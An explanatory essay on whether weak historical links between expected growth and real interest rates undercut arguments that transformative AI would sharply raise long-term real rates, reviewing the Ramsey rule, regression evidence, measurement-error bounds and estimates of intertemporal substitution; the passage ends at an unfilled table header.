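# Does a Weak Historical Link Between Growth and Interest Rates Matter If AI Growth Would Be Enormous?

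## Why should faster expected growth raise interest rates, and what is in dispute?

Economists have long linked interest rates to expected economic growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher return before they will lend. In past data this link is weak, and economists disagree about its size. But in those data growth expectations moved by only a few percentage points, while some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) involve growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. If investors came to believe such a forecast, interest rates might have to rise enough to be easily noticed, even if the link is weak. But estimates from ordinary times might not apply to growth that fast.

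The question became a subject of active debate in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, researchers then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years, long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates would be high. Because rates were low, they concluded that investors either did not expect the transformation or were badly wrong.

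### Real rates and the bonds that show them

A lender who earns 4 percent a year while prices rise by 2.5 percent can buy about 1.5 percent more with the money after a year. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus the inflation that people expect over the life of the loan.

Expected inflation can't be observed directly, so the real rate on an ordinary bond is hard to measure. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, gives an example. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the year ahead. A researcher who used past inflation as the forecast would have estimated a real rate one percentage point lower than one who used the survey. An error of that size is about as large as many of the changes in expected growth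 that researchers try to relate to real rates.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so a buyer locks in a real yield. The US has issued them as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) since 1997, and the British data that Chow and colleagues use begin in 1985. The yields also include some compensation for the risk that real rates will change and for the bonds being harder to trade than ordinary government debt. Chow and colleagues think both distortions are probably modest.

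The rates that matter for the debate about AI are long-term real yields, meaning the average yearly real return that a buyer locks in today on a bond lasting ten to thirty years. A thirty-year yield depends on what investors expect over all thirty years, so a boom they expect only in the 2040s should raise it now. Short-term rates are a much poorer guide because central banks move them. When a central bank raises its rate to fight inflation, spending drops and growth slows because prices and wages adjust slowly. High real rates then coincide with low growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts for the long run. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US thirty-year real yield at 2.75 percent at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range.

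### One saver's choice

The theory starts with a saver who consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ = (1 + g)C₀ next year, where g is expected growth. The saver must decide whether to give up one unit of consumption now, lend it at the real interest rate r, and consume 1 + r extra units next year.

The effect of expected growth on interest rates depends on marginal utility, the value to a person of one more unit of consumption, which normally falls as the person gets richer. Economists often assume that marginal utility is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra unit is then worth half as much to them when γ = 1 and a quarter as much when γ = 2.

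Giving up a unit today costs the saver C₀^(−γ). The 1 + r units next year bring (1 + r)C₁^(−γ), which the saver marks down by a factor of 1 + ρ out of impatience, the plain preference for having things sooner. The saver has no wish to lend more or less when cost and benefit match:

C₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) C₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

Substituting (1 + g)C₀ for C₁ and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

and, when the rates are small, this is close to

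r = ρ + γg

Economists call the last line the Ramsey rule. The real rate equals impatience plus γ times expected growth. The growth coefficient, γ, is how many percentage points the real rate rises for each extra point of expected growth.

A single saver takes the interest rate as given, but the rate depends on what all savers and borrowers do together. If everybody tries to borrow against a richer future at once, nobody is left to lend, because next year's goods do not exist yet. The rate has to rise until people are content to consume only what is available now. Halperin suggested in Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*, another podcast interview, that asset prices reflect something like an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, so wealthier people's expectations count for more.

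Borrowing by firms also pushes rates up. A company that expects large profits from AI will borrow to build data centres, and it competes for the same savings. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentioned a bond issue of roughly $27 billion by Meta and thought such borrowing was probably raising rates already. The Ramsey rule leaves out this effect.

The inverse of the growth coefficient, 1/γ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. Under the rule, if the real rate rises by one percentage point, people put off some spending, so their consumption grows 1/γ points faster than before. People who shift spending easily need little inducement to do it, so for them γ is low and expected growth barely moves the rate. Economists usually set the elasticity between 0.2 and 2, according to Chow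 and colleagues, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. The symbol σ stands for the growth coefficient in the forum post but for its inverse in the November 2023 paper, and people in the debate use "elasticity" loosely for both.

### Thirty percent growth and a 31 percent interest rate

Chow and colleagues apply the rule to transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. They quantify this using researcher Tom Davidson's 2021 definition of "explosive growth" as growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the modern rate.

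Their benchmark sets impatience at 1 percent and the growth coefficient at 1. Per-person growth of 1 percent then gives a real rate of 2 percent, near what governments in rich countries were paying. Growth of 30 percent gives a real rate of 31 percent. The exact formula gives nearly the same result, 1.01 × 1.30 = 1.313, or 31.3 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in the data Chow and colleagues had assembled for the forum post.

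Two conditions come with this figure. It assumes that investors are certain of the growth rate, which the authors say themselves. And the g in the rule is growth in consumption, while the 30 percent threshold refers to output. If firms put most of the extra output into more chips and power stations, consumption could lag behind for years. What matters for a bond, as the authors note, is whether people end up consuming much more before it matures. (They add that a risk of human extinction would raise rates as well, since people who do not expect to be alive have no reason to save.)

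Chow and colleagues most recently revised their paper in June 2026, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; updated July 2026) describes that version. The consumption argument is unchanged. Chow and colleagues now report that, across countries, medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realised growth. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship. An appendix lists several models in which AI could raise growth expectations while real yields stay flat or fall.

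### Would the shock drown out everything else?

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues name slower population growth, longer retirements and an ageing population as influences on real rates besides economic growth. But they write that growth of 30 percent a year could reasonably be expected to "drown out the impact of any other factors".

This argument is appealing because even a small coefficient implies a large effect if growth rises enough. Suppose the true coefficient were only 0.2, well below the usual range. A rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would still add 5.6 percentage points to the real rate, which is more than the highest rate in their data. On this view, researchers' trouble finding the link in the past hardly matters, because they were looking for the effect of a point or two of growth among other forces at least as strong.

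In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that growth of 30 percent, or even of 10 percent or more, would certainly push rates up a lot, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the Covid recession, probably because of monetary policy, and a couple of points from faster growth could easily be missed in a rise of that size. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin doubted that models of the economy and financial markets predict much at all, and so looked only at "giant changes" in rates. The argument is meant as a check on the most dramatic forecasts, and Halperin has declined to turn a given yield into a probability of transformative AI.

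The opposing view is that a link between growth and interest rates that is barely visible when growth varies by a few percentage points cannot be scaled up thirtyfold. One argument for this view, made in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), is that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite periods of high productivity, such as the 1920s. The blogger suggests that this long decline might outweigh the effect of a productivity boom, but admits to not knowing.

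Ordinary booms like the 1920s came nowhere near 30 percent growth, so they are too small to count for or against the theory at that rate. Chow and colleagues partly concede this. In the forum post they fit a straight line to past rates and growth, then warn that a linear relation may not hold for a change as massive as transformative AI. Their main calculation uses a model instead, so the result at 30 percent rests largely on the theory and only a little on the historical record.

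A similar exchange took place in the Justified Posteriors interview, about a different paper, on whether automated research could make growth explode. The economist Seth Benzell asked how anyone could apply today's parameters to such a strange world. Halperin agreed, and saw no reason to expect them to stay stable through ten orders of magnitude of growth. Those parameters describe research, not saving, so his answer does not settle anything about interest rates, but it is fair to ask the same question of anyone who multiplies γ by 28.

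### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three things that need different evidence.

One point in dispute is the size of the coefficient γ. If γ lies anywhere in the usual range of 0.5 to 5, the move from 2 to 30 percent growth adds at least 14 points to the real rate, and the first side is clearly right. To keep the rise below 3 points, γ would have to be about 0.1 or less. Past data are direct evidence about γ, but any error in the estimate is multiplied by the change in growth. An error of 0.2 shifts the predicted rate by 0.2 points when growth rises by one point, and by 5.6 points when it rises by 28.

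The coefficient γ may also change at very high growth. The power form of marginal utility keeps it constant, but only because economists chose that form. A decade of 2 percent growth leaves people about 22 percent better off, while a decade of 30 percent growth lets them consume nearly fourteen times as much. Data from normal times show, at best, how the value of an extra unit of consumption changes over the smaller increase. Chow and colleagues say that growth raises real rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. Whether it would do so depends on what people get more of, and Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects for this reason that "economic growth" is not really one thing. A more precise estimate of γ from the past thirty years would not help much with either question.

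The remaining question is how uncertainty about growth affects interest rates, and it would arise even if everyone agreed that γ was 1 and constant. Investors are not certain of 30 percent growth, and a bond's price depends on the discount factor rather than on the average growth rate they expect. The discount factor is what one unit of consumption in a given future situation is worth today. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the price of a safe bond that pays one unit is the average of the discount factor over all the situations that might arise. That unit is worth very little in a future where AI has made everyone rich and much more in one where AI disappoints, so the disappointing futures account for most of the price. Investors who give explosive growth a one in ten chance will therefore add less than a tenth of 28 points to the yield they demand.

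Uncertainty also gives people a reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Andrey Fradkin, who hosts the podcast with Benzell, found this a more natural response to AI than the run-down of savings that Chow and colleagues describe, since most people can imagine a wide range of middling outcomes between utopia and extinction. The effect has a simple formula when growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

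r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

where Var is the variance of growth. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, roughly what one might assume for a calm economy, the last term takes less than a tenth of a point off the real rate. With a standard deviation of 20 points it takes off 8, enough to cancel four extra points of expected growth.

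## How weak has the link been in past data?

The Ramsey rule does not give a value for the growth coefficient γ, so economists have to estimate it. Most studies before 2023 compared real interest rates with economic growth over long periods and found that the relationship was weak, absent or negative, depending on the years and countries. Chow and colleagues used different data and found a positive relationship.

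### Studies that found little or nothing

In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015, published in the *IMF Economic Review* in 2016), Hamilton, Harris and colleagues studied where US real rates would settle in the medium term and how much that depends on growth. They used short-term rates that central banks set or steer. For the US since 1954, this is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. To get the real rate, they subtracted the inflation predicted by a statistical model fitted to past inflation. They measured growth using realised GDP growth.

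Researchers averaged growth and interest rates over whole business cycles or over ten years to remove short-run swings, then calculated the correlation between the averages. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two series have no straight-line relationship. In each of the four US comparisons, leaving out a few years reverses the correlation's sign.

| US averages | Correlation, all years | What they left out | Correlation without it |
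|---|---|---|---|
| Seven business cycles, quarterly data | −0.40 | Cycle ending in 1981 | +0.32 |
| 29 business cycles, annual data | +0.23 | Cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 | −0.23 |
| Ten-year averages, quarterly data | +0.39 | Years after 2007 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year averages, annual data | −0.25 | 1930 to 1950 | +0.31 |

The 1981 cycle is poor evidence about the long run because it lasted barely more than a year and the Federal Reserve was holding real rates high to bring down inflation, which slowed growth. The Depression and the Second World War distort the ten-year averages. US output grew by about 10 percent a year between 1934 and 1944, but much of the later increase was war production that households could not consume, and real rates during the war were strongly negative.

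Hamilton and colleagues accept that someone who believes the theory could therefore defend leaving those years out. But they chose which years to drop after looking at their plots, and dropping other years turns a positive correlation negative. The results for other rich countries are just as fragile. The correlation was positive when they averaged over the ten, twenty, thirty or forty years to 2014, but removing Australia made the thirty-year correlation negative. They concluded that the evidence for a positive link is modest at best and that other influences dominate. They did not interpret magnitudes, so the paper contains no estimate of γ.

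The Ramsey rule relates interest rates to consumption growth, but Hamilton and colleagues used output instead because the consumption version had performed badly in a large earlier literature. With impatience of 4 percent a year, a growth coefficient of 1 and consumption growth of 2 percent, the rule gives an average real rate of 6 percent, which is implausibly high. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. But the puzzle is about the average level of rates, and a rule can get that level wrong by several points and still be right about how much rates change when growth changes.

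Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, looked at sources of growth separately, using US data running mostly from 1890 to 2016. Real rates tended to be higher when total hours worked grew quickly, but not when productivity did. Output growth is roughly the sum of the two, but the g in the Ramsey rule is growth per person, which over long periods comes mainly from productivity, as growth from AI would. Their result therefore counts against the theory more than a weak correlation with total output would.

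A study that first circulated in 2017 raises a similar doubt. It uses data from many countries, going back to the gold standard, to test whether the standard influences on saving and investment are a reliable guide to real rates, and it casts doubt on them. Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2022) extended that work in *Online Appendix to "Why So Low for So Long?"*. They dropped inequality and life expectancy from the influences so that they could cover 17 countries, and got roughly the same results. Andrews and Farboodi count the 2017 study, along with a 2013 working paper by Bruce Hansen and Ananth Seshadri, among those that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates.

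Forecasters don't agree on the link either. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, private forecasters lowered their expectations for long-run US growth without changing their long-run projections of the real short-term rate, which amounts to a coefficient of zero. Hamilton and colleagues report that Federal Reserve officials cut their longer-run projections for growth and for the federal funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point each, and left their inflation projection at 2 percent. That amounts to a coefficient of 1, but the revision is small and the result depends on the starting date. Counted from January 2012, the officials cut their funds rate projection by half a point.

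### Seven centuries of long-term rates

Most of this work uses short-term rates, but *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) uses long-term rates. Its data cover government debt in advanced economies with an average maturity of just over ten years, and exclude short-term loans and loans that rulers forced lenders to make.

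One study found that real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century since the 1300s. When a shock pushed rates away from this trend, half of the gap usually closed within one to three years. For most of the period, rates moved in the opposite direction to growth in output and population. The 2023 Marginal Revolution post raised this kind of long decline as a possible counterweight to an AI boom.

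However, a negative correlation between two slow trends is weak evidence about γ. Output per person in western Europe hardly grew before 1800 and has since grown by perhaps one or two percent a year. If γ were 1, that acceleration should have raised real rates by one or two points. Over the same two centuries, the downward trend in real rates would have lowered them by more than three points. Falling rates and rising growth are therefore compatible with a γ of 1 if something else caused the downward trend. Rogoff and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including easier trading in bonds, a lower risk of default, and an effect of greater wealth on people's impatience.

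Whether real interest rates appear to have declined also depends on the period studied. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective* finds no decline when only the last 150 years of data are used.

### Inflation-linked yields and ten-year forecasts

Chow and colleagues used different measures of both real rates and growth. For real rates, they used ten-year yields on inflation-linked bonds from up to fourteen countries. For growth, they used ten-year forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They also built a wider sample using forecasts for 89 countries. In that sample, the real rate is the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond minus forecasters' expected inflation over the same ten years. They subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default from both measures of the real rate.

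They then fitted straight lines to the data. The top row of the table relates the level of the real rate to the level of expected growth, and the other rows relate changes in the real rate to changes in expected growth. If the theory holds and nothing else interferes, each coefficient is an estimate of γ. The figure in brackets is R², the share of the variation in real rates that the fitted line accounts for. All the numbers come from the November 2023 draft.

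| | Inflation-linked yields, GDP growth | Inflation-linked yields, consumption growth | Ordinary yields minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Ordinary yields minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.65 (0.27) | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.19 (0.01) |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.99 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.23 (0.01) |
| Two-year change | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.02) |
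| Five-year change | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.04) | 0.82 (0.08) |

All sixteen coefficients are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The same countries and years recur throughout, so the sixteen results are not independent. Chow and colleagues prefer the regressions on changes because errors in the level of a country's real rate affect them less. The twelve coefficients from those regressions range from 0.23 to 0.99 and average 0.53, and the six that use inflation-linked yields average 0.56. The R² values are low, so most of the movement in real rates has other causes, but a low R² does not by itself mean that the coefficient is small.

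The regressions in levels have about 400 observations for inflation-linked yields and about 2,000 for ordinary ones. For five-year changes, the inflation-linked sample has only 183 observations, many of which cover overlapping years. Individual coefficients are therefore imprecise. The highest, 0.99, has a standard error of 0.26, so values from about 0.5 to 1.5 are consistent with it.

In the draft's abstract, Chow and colleagues claim that higher growth expectations *cause* higher real rates. They planned to support this with patent announcements, which provide news about future growth but have little to do with interest rates. They had not yet written the section on patents in November 2023, so the table shows only correlations.

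They also compared yields in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with later growth. Higher yields were followed by faster growth over the next ten, fifteen and twenty years. Using the line fitted to the ten-year data, they calculated that a US real yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 predicts growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, and a UK yield of −0.2 percent predicts 0.7 percent. On that line, one extra percentage point of yield goes with roughly one extra point of growth. They rightly warn against taking this seriously. The US series starts in 1999, so by the end of 2022 only fourteen year-end yields could be compared with a full decade of growth, and those decades overlap heavily.

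### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate expected inflation. A model fitted to past inflation is slow to reflect turning points, as the September 2023 example showed. Hamilton and colleagues partly address this problem, since their quarterly forecasts for the US had a correlation of 0.95 with later inflation. But those forecasts are short-range, while a ten-year real rate requires a ten-year inflation forecast, and past inflation is a much poorer guide over that period.

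Realised growth is also an imperfect measure of expected growth. Few lenders in 1934 probably expected output to more than double in ten years, so we can't learn from the rates they accepted how they would have responded to such a forecast. Errors of this kind usually bias the estimated coefficient towards zero. Chow and colleagues reduce the problem by using surveys of professional forecasters, though bond investors may have different expectations.

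The maturity of the interest rate matters because central banks move short-term rates, which reverses the sign of the relationship between growth and rates over the business cycle. Averaging over a decade removes some of this effect. Ten-year yields should be less affected even before averaging, because investors expect central bank interventions to be temporary.

Switching to long maturities may not fully solve this problem. In the model in Nagel's *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (2026), people base their inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through and do not foresee that short-term real rates will later reverse. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones, for reasons unrelated to growth. If the model is right, data on long-term rates still include a good deal of the effect of monetary policy.

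Default risk is another problem. Chow and colleagues note that real rates in the seven-century data jump during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay. Their own correction for default risk also has a problem. They estimate the probability of default from the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, assuming that a lender would recover 60 percent of the money. They then subtract the full yearly probability of default from the yield, even though a lender would lose only 40 percent of the money in a default.

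Suppose insurance against default costs 1 percent a year. Chow and colleagues' formula turns this into a default probability of about 2.5 percent a year. But a lender who gets 60 percent back after a default loses only 40 percent, so the expected loss is 1 percent a year, and subtracting 2.5 points from the interest rate is too much. Emerging markets tend to have both higher default risk and higher growth forecasts, so this error would lower the coefficient, especially in the wider sample. It could be one reason the coefficient in levels is only 0.19 there. Subtracting the price of the insurance directly is simpler and avoids the error. Chow and colleagues report that when they do this, the results remain significant and in the same direction.

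Ageing probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Lunsford and West found lower real rates when people aged 40 to 64 made up more of the population, which fits the idea that people save most in those years. In many rich countries, the population aged and growth forecasts fell during the same decades, so ageing may have caused part of the fall in rates that a regression in levels attributes to growth. Using changes instead of levels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Chow and colleagues' five-year comparison, inflation-linked yields fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points even where growth forecasts had not changed, so other forces were pushing rates down.

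Coefficients from cross-country data may also understate how much real interest rates would rise in a worldwide boom, which is what most forecasts of AI-driven growth describe. If savers can lend abroad, a country's real rate depends on growth elsewhere as well as at home, so faster growth in one country raises its rate less than faster growth worldwide would. Hamilton and colleagues cite a model in which the rate is a weighted sum of domestic and foreign growth, and they find that the US rate tends to return to a long-run world rate.

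### How much did expected growth vary?

All of these estimates rest on small differences in growth. For the row of the table that compares one survey with the next, Chow and colleagues dropped revisions to expected GDP growth larger than half a percentage point as probable noise. Without that filter, the coefficients keep their signs and most stay significant. The regressions in levels cover a wider range of growth rates because they pool countries. Still, ten-year growth forecasts for rich countries mostly lie between about 1 and 3 percent, and even those for the fastest-growing emerging markets have seldom gone much above 7 or 8 percent.

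The older studies mostly measure actual growth, which varied more than expected growth. Ten-year average growth in the US since the 1960s has ranged from roughly 1.5 to 5 percent. It reached about 10 percent in the decade to 1944, the highest in the annual data of Hamilton and colleagues, but few people had expected it. Lunsford and West cover much the same US history. In the data of Rogoff and colleagues, the main change is a rise over centuries from almost no growth per person to one or two percent a year. None of the studies includes a period in which lenders in a rich country expected growth of even 10 percent a year.

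### Which coefficients are reasonable?

On this evidence, a coefficient between about 0.2 and 1 is reasonable, with 0.5 as a middle value. These numbers come almost entirely from one preliminary draft, because the older studies mostly report correlations or just the sign of the link. Open capital markets and the heavy correction for default risk probably make the estimates too low, while ageing probably makes the estimates in levels too high.

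A coefficient of zero remains possible, mainly because of Lunsford and West's findings on productivity, but it is less likely than the older literature suggests. Much of that literature used short-term rates and realised growth, both of which hide a positive link. Little in the data supports the upper part of the range of 0.5 to 5 that economists usually assume. The benchmark of 1 that Chow and colleagues used to get a real rate of 31 percent is at the top of the range of estimates from their own regressions.

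## Does a weak correlation mean a small effect?

Most of the older studies report correlations, which measure how closely real rates follow expected growth. The growth coefficient, γ, is how far rates move when expected growth changes by one percentage point, and a correlation alone doesn't determine it. Rates can respond strongly to expected growth and still be weakly correlated with it, because many other things move them too.

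### Other influences lower only the correlation

Suppose the real rate is

r = ρ + γg + e

where e stands for everything besides expected growth that moves rates, such as ageing or central bank policy, and is unrelated to g. In a large sample, a regression of r on g gives the coefficient

b = Cov(g, r) / Var(g) = γ

and the share of the variation in rates that the fitted line accounts for is

R² = γ²Var(g) / (γ²Var(g) + Var(e))

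The other influences affect R² but not b. Suppose γ is 1, expected growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the other influences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. R² is then 0.10, and the correlation is 0.32. Doubling the standard deviation of the other influences lowers the correlation to 0.16, but γ is still 1.

If the true correlation is 0.32, a sample of seven observations will show a negative correlation about a quarter of the time. Hamilton and colleagues had seven business cycles in their quarterly US data. In a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in either direction to differ significantly from zero on a standard test. Their figure of −0.40 is therefore compatible with both a γ of 1 and a γ of zero.

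The formula for R² also supports the claim that very fast growth would outweigh the other influences on interest rates. If γ stays at 1 and the standard deviation of the other influences stays at 1.5 points, but that of expected growth is 10 points, R² rises to 0.98, even though savers behave exactly as before.

Other influences do make the estimate of b less precise, though a large sample can make up for that. When Chow and colleagues used ordinary bonds, R² was only 0.01. The coefficient was small, at 0.19, but its standard error was 0.04, which puts it almost five standard errors from zero.

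### Noise in the growth forecasts

Surveys of forecasters only approximate the growth that bond investors expect. Call the survey figure w = g + u, where u is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. *Error-in-Variables Problem* (2025), a one-page derivation, shows what happens when a researcher regresses on w in place of g. The covariance with rates is still γVar(g), because the noise has no effect on rates. But the variance of w includes the noise, so the coefficient becomes

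b = γ × Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the survey that reflects real changes in expectations. If half the variation is noise, the estimated coefficient is half the true one. A larger sample doesn't correct this bias towards zero.

Errors in measuring the real rate, by contrast, become part of e. They lower R² but do not bias b as long as they are unrelated to growth. Chow and colleagues attribute the lower coefficient for ordinary bonds partly to the many emerging markets in that sample, where inflation risk and default risk make up more of the interest rate and real rates are harder to measure. These problems account for the low R², but they account for the low coefficient only if the errors are related to growth, as the heavy correction for default risk probably is.

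Regressions on changes can make the noise in the forecasts worse, because subtracting one survey from the next removes the stable part of people's expectations but keeps the errors of both surveys. Expectations have more time to move over longer gaps, so noise should lower the coefficient less. With ordinary bonds and consumption growth, the coefficient is more than three times as high over five years as between consecutive surveys, but with inflation-linked bonds and GDP growth it falls by more than half. Noise in the forecasts therefore probably explains some of the pattern, but not all of it.

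### Running the regression both ways

Nobody knows how noisy the surveys are, but the data still limit how much damage the noise can have done. Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, traces the method to the statistician Corrado Gini in 1921. The researcher runs the regression a second time with the variables swapped, so that rates explain growth, and then inverts the result to get another estimate of γ:

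Var(r) / Cov(w, r) = b / R²

Substituting the expressions for r and w shows that this equals

γ + Var(e) / (γVar(g))

which is too high unless nothing except growth moves rates. The ordinary regression is too low unless the surveys contain no noise. If noise in the surveys is the only fault, the true coefficient therefore lies between b and b/R².

The table applies this to three of the regressions that use consumption growth. The last column gives the share of the variation in the surveys that would have to be noise for γ to reach the upper limit.

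| Data from Chow and colleagues | b (lower limit) | R² | b/R² (upper limit) | Noise needed at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-linked yields, levels | 0.65 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 73% |
| Inflation-linked yields, five-year changes | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 90% |
| Ordinary yields minus forecast inflation, levels | 0.19 | 0.01 | 19 | 99% |

The data with the weakest correlation allow the highest coefficient. If the spread of rates and the spread of forecasts stay the same, halving the correlation halves the lower limit and doubles the upper one. A weak correlation therefore widens the range of possible coefficients, and a sceptic can't use it to show that the coefficient is low. (The figure of 19 is itself rough. An R² that rounds to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the upper limit between 13 and 38.)

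The upper limits are unrealistic. A γ of 2.4 would require that ageing, monetary policy and everything else had no effect on real rates. A γ of 19 would also require almost all the variation in growth forecasts to be noise, even though the sample includes both stagnant rich countries and fast-growing emerging markets. If half the variation is noise, which is already a lot, the inflation-linked data give a γ of 1.3 and the ordinary bonds give 0.38.

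Erickson notes that researchers rarely use the method, because the range is often too wide to be useful. In that paper's example, the range is 0.1 to 10 and the R² is 0.01, the same as for the ordinary bonds.

### Errors that are related to each other

The limits hold only if the noise in the surveys is unrelated to the other influences on rates, and it may not be. In a boom, forecasters may project the current pace of growth too far ahead, just when the central bank is keeping rates high. The central bank's effect on rates would then appear in the regression as an effect of growth.

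Erickson shows that the limits on γ don't change if the correlation between the two errors is zero or negative. If it is positive but smaller than the correlation between the survey and the interest rate, the range widens but still contains only positive numbers. If the error correlation could be as large as the one between the survey and the interest rate, γ could have any value, including a negative one.

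A weak correlation makes the sign of the coefficient easier to overturn, though we can infer little from it about the coefficient's size. For the inflation-linked data in levels, the correlation is about 0.52, so the errors would have to be closely related to put the sign in doubt. For the ordinary bonds, it is about 0.1, so a slight connection between the errors would be enough.

If a third factor affects both growth itself and real rates, even b is not a lower limit. Suppose γ is 0.2, and ageing reduces expected growth by one point while also lowering rates directly by 0.4 points as people save for retirement. Rates fall by 0.6 points in total. A regression that leaves out ageing gives a coefficient of 0.6, three times the true value, so the whole range from b to b/R² is too high.

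Adding ageing to the regression may not fully solve the problem, because researchers measure the effect of ageing on saving imperfectly too, and Leamer and Klepper (1984) show that the method becomes more fragile when several variables contain errors. With growth and ageing as explanations, there are three regressions to compare, one with each variable on the left-hand side. If all three imply the same signs for the coefficients, the true values lie within the region that the estimates span. If any sign differs, the data do not limit the true values unless the researcher has outside information about how serious the errors are. Differing signs are a real danger here, because in the older literature on growth and interest rates, the sign changes when a researcher drops a single business cycle.

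### What households do when interest rates change

A separate line of research estimates γ by measuring how consumption growth responds to interest rates. This response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals 1/γ. If the elasticity is 0.1, a rate one percentage point higher makes people want their consumption to grow only 0.1 points faster. So if consumption is going to grow a full point faster, the rate must rise by 10 points before people are content with that path.

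In *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, Hall (1988) found no strong evidence in twentieth-century US data that the elasticity is positive. Real returns rose and fell after the war, while consumption growth barely changed. Hall judged that the elasticity "may even be zero and is probably not above .2", which would make γ at least 5.

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If consumption growth hardly varies while interest rates swing widely, a regression of rates on growth may also find little connection, which would naturally suggest that γ is small. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak* (Yogo 2004) describes this contradiction in earlier work by John Campbell on US data from 1947 to 1998. Regressing consumption growth on the interest rate gave a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.28 for the elasticity, so a positive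 γ would have to be at least 3.6. Regressing the interest rate on consumption growth gave an interval of −0.73 to 2.14 for γ itself.

Yogo traces the conflict to how economists run these regressions. Unexpected events affect consumption and asset returns together, so researchers use only the part of the right-hand variable that they can predict from instruments, which are earlier data such as past inflation. These instruments predict the real interest rate fairly well but hardly predict consumption growth. When the prediction is poor, the estimate can be badly off and its confidence interval misleading, so the regression with the interest rate on the right is more trustworthy.

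Yogo used tests that remain valid even when the predictors are poor. In quarterly data for eleven rich countries, the confidence interval for the elasticity never went above 0.5, and for the US its upper end was about 0.2. That implies γ is at least 2 in every country and at least about 5 in the US. But the elasticity was not significantly different from zero in any country, and the annual US data were too uninformative for two of the three tests to set any limit.

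Published estimates tend to be higher than this, partly because researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that this selective reporting raised the average by about 0.5. After correcting for it, Havranek got an average of zero for studies of whole economies. Estimates are higher in studies of individual households, and in studies of rich people and people who own shares or bonds. The choices of these last two groups matter most for bond yields, so a somewhat higher elasticity, and a lower γ, is appropriate for them.

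All of these studies share a weakness because interest rates and consumption both respond to the state of the economy. Best, Cloyne and colleagues avoided this problem in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (2018, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020) by using a feature of British mortgage pricing. British banks charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it exceeds certain fractions of the home's value, such as 75 or 80 percent. At 80 percent, the rate jumps by almost half a percentage point. A homeowner who refinances can borrow a little less, giving up some spending now to pay the lower rate for the next few years.

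In data on more than 550,000 refinanced mortgages, many borrowers stopped just below a threshold, which shows that they noticed it, but they did not cut their borrowing by much to get there. If the elasticity were 1, people would have moved down past several thresholds, and all loans above 70 percent would have been right at a threshold. The data look nothing like that, and the researchers estimate an elasticity of about 0.1. They found too few inattentive borrowers to change this result. They estimated the number from the loans just above each threshold, which almost nobody who understood the terms would choose.

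Best and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Gruber (2013), which used differences in taxes on capital income and found an elasticity of about 2. The table converts each estimate into a growth coefficient.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
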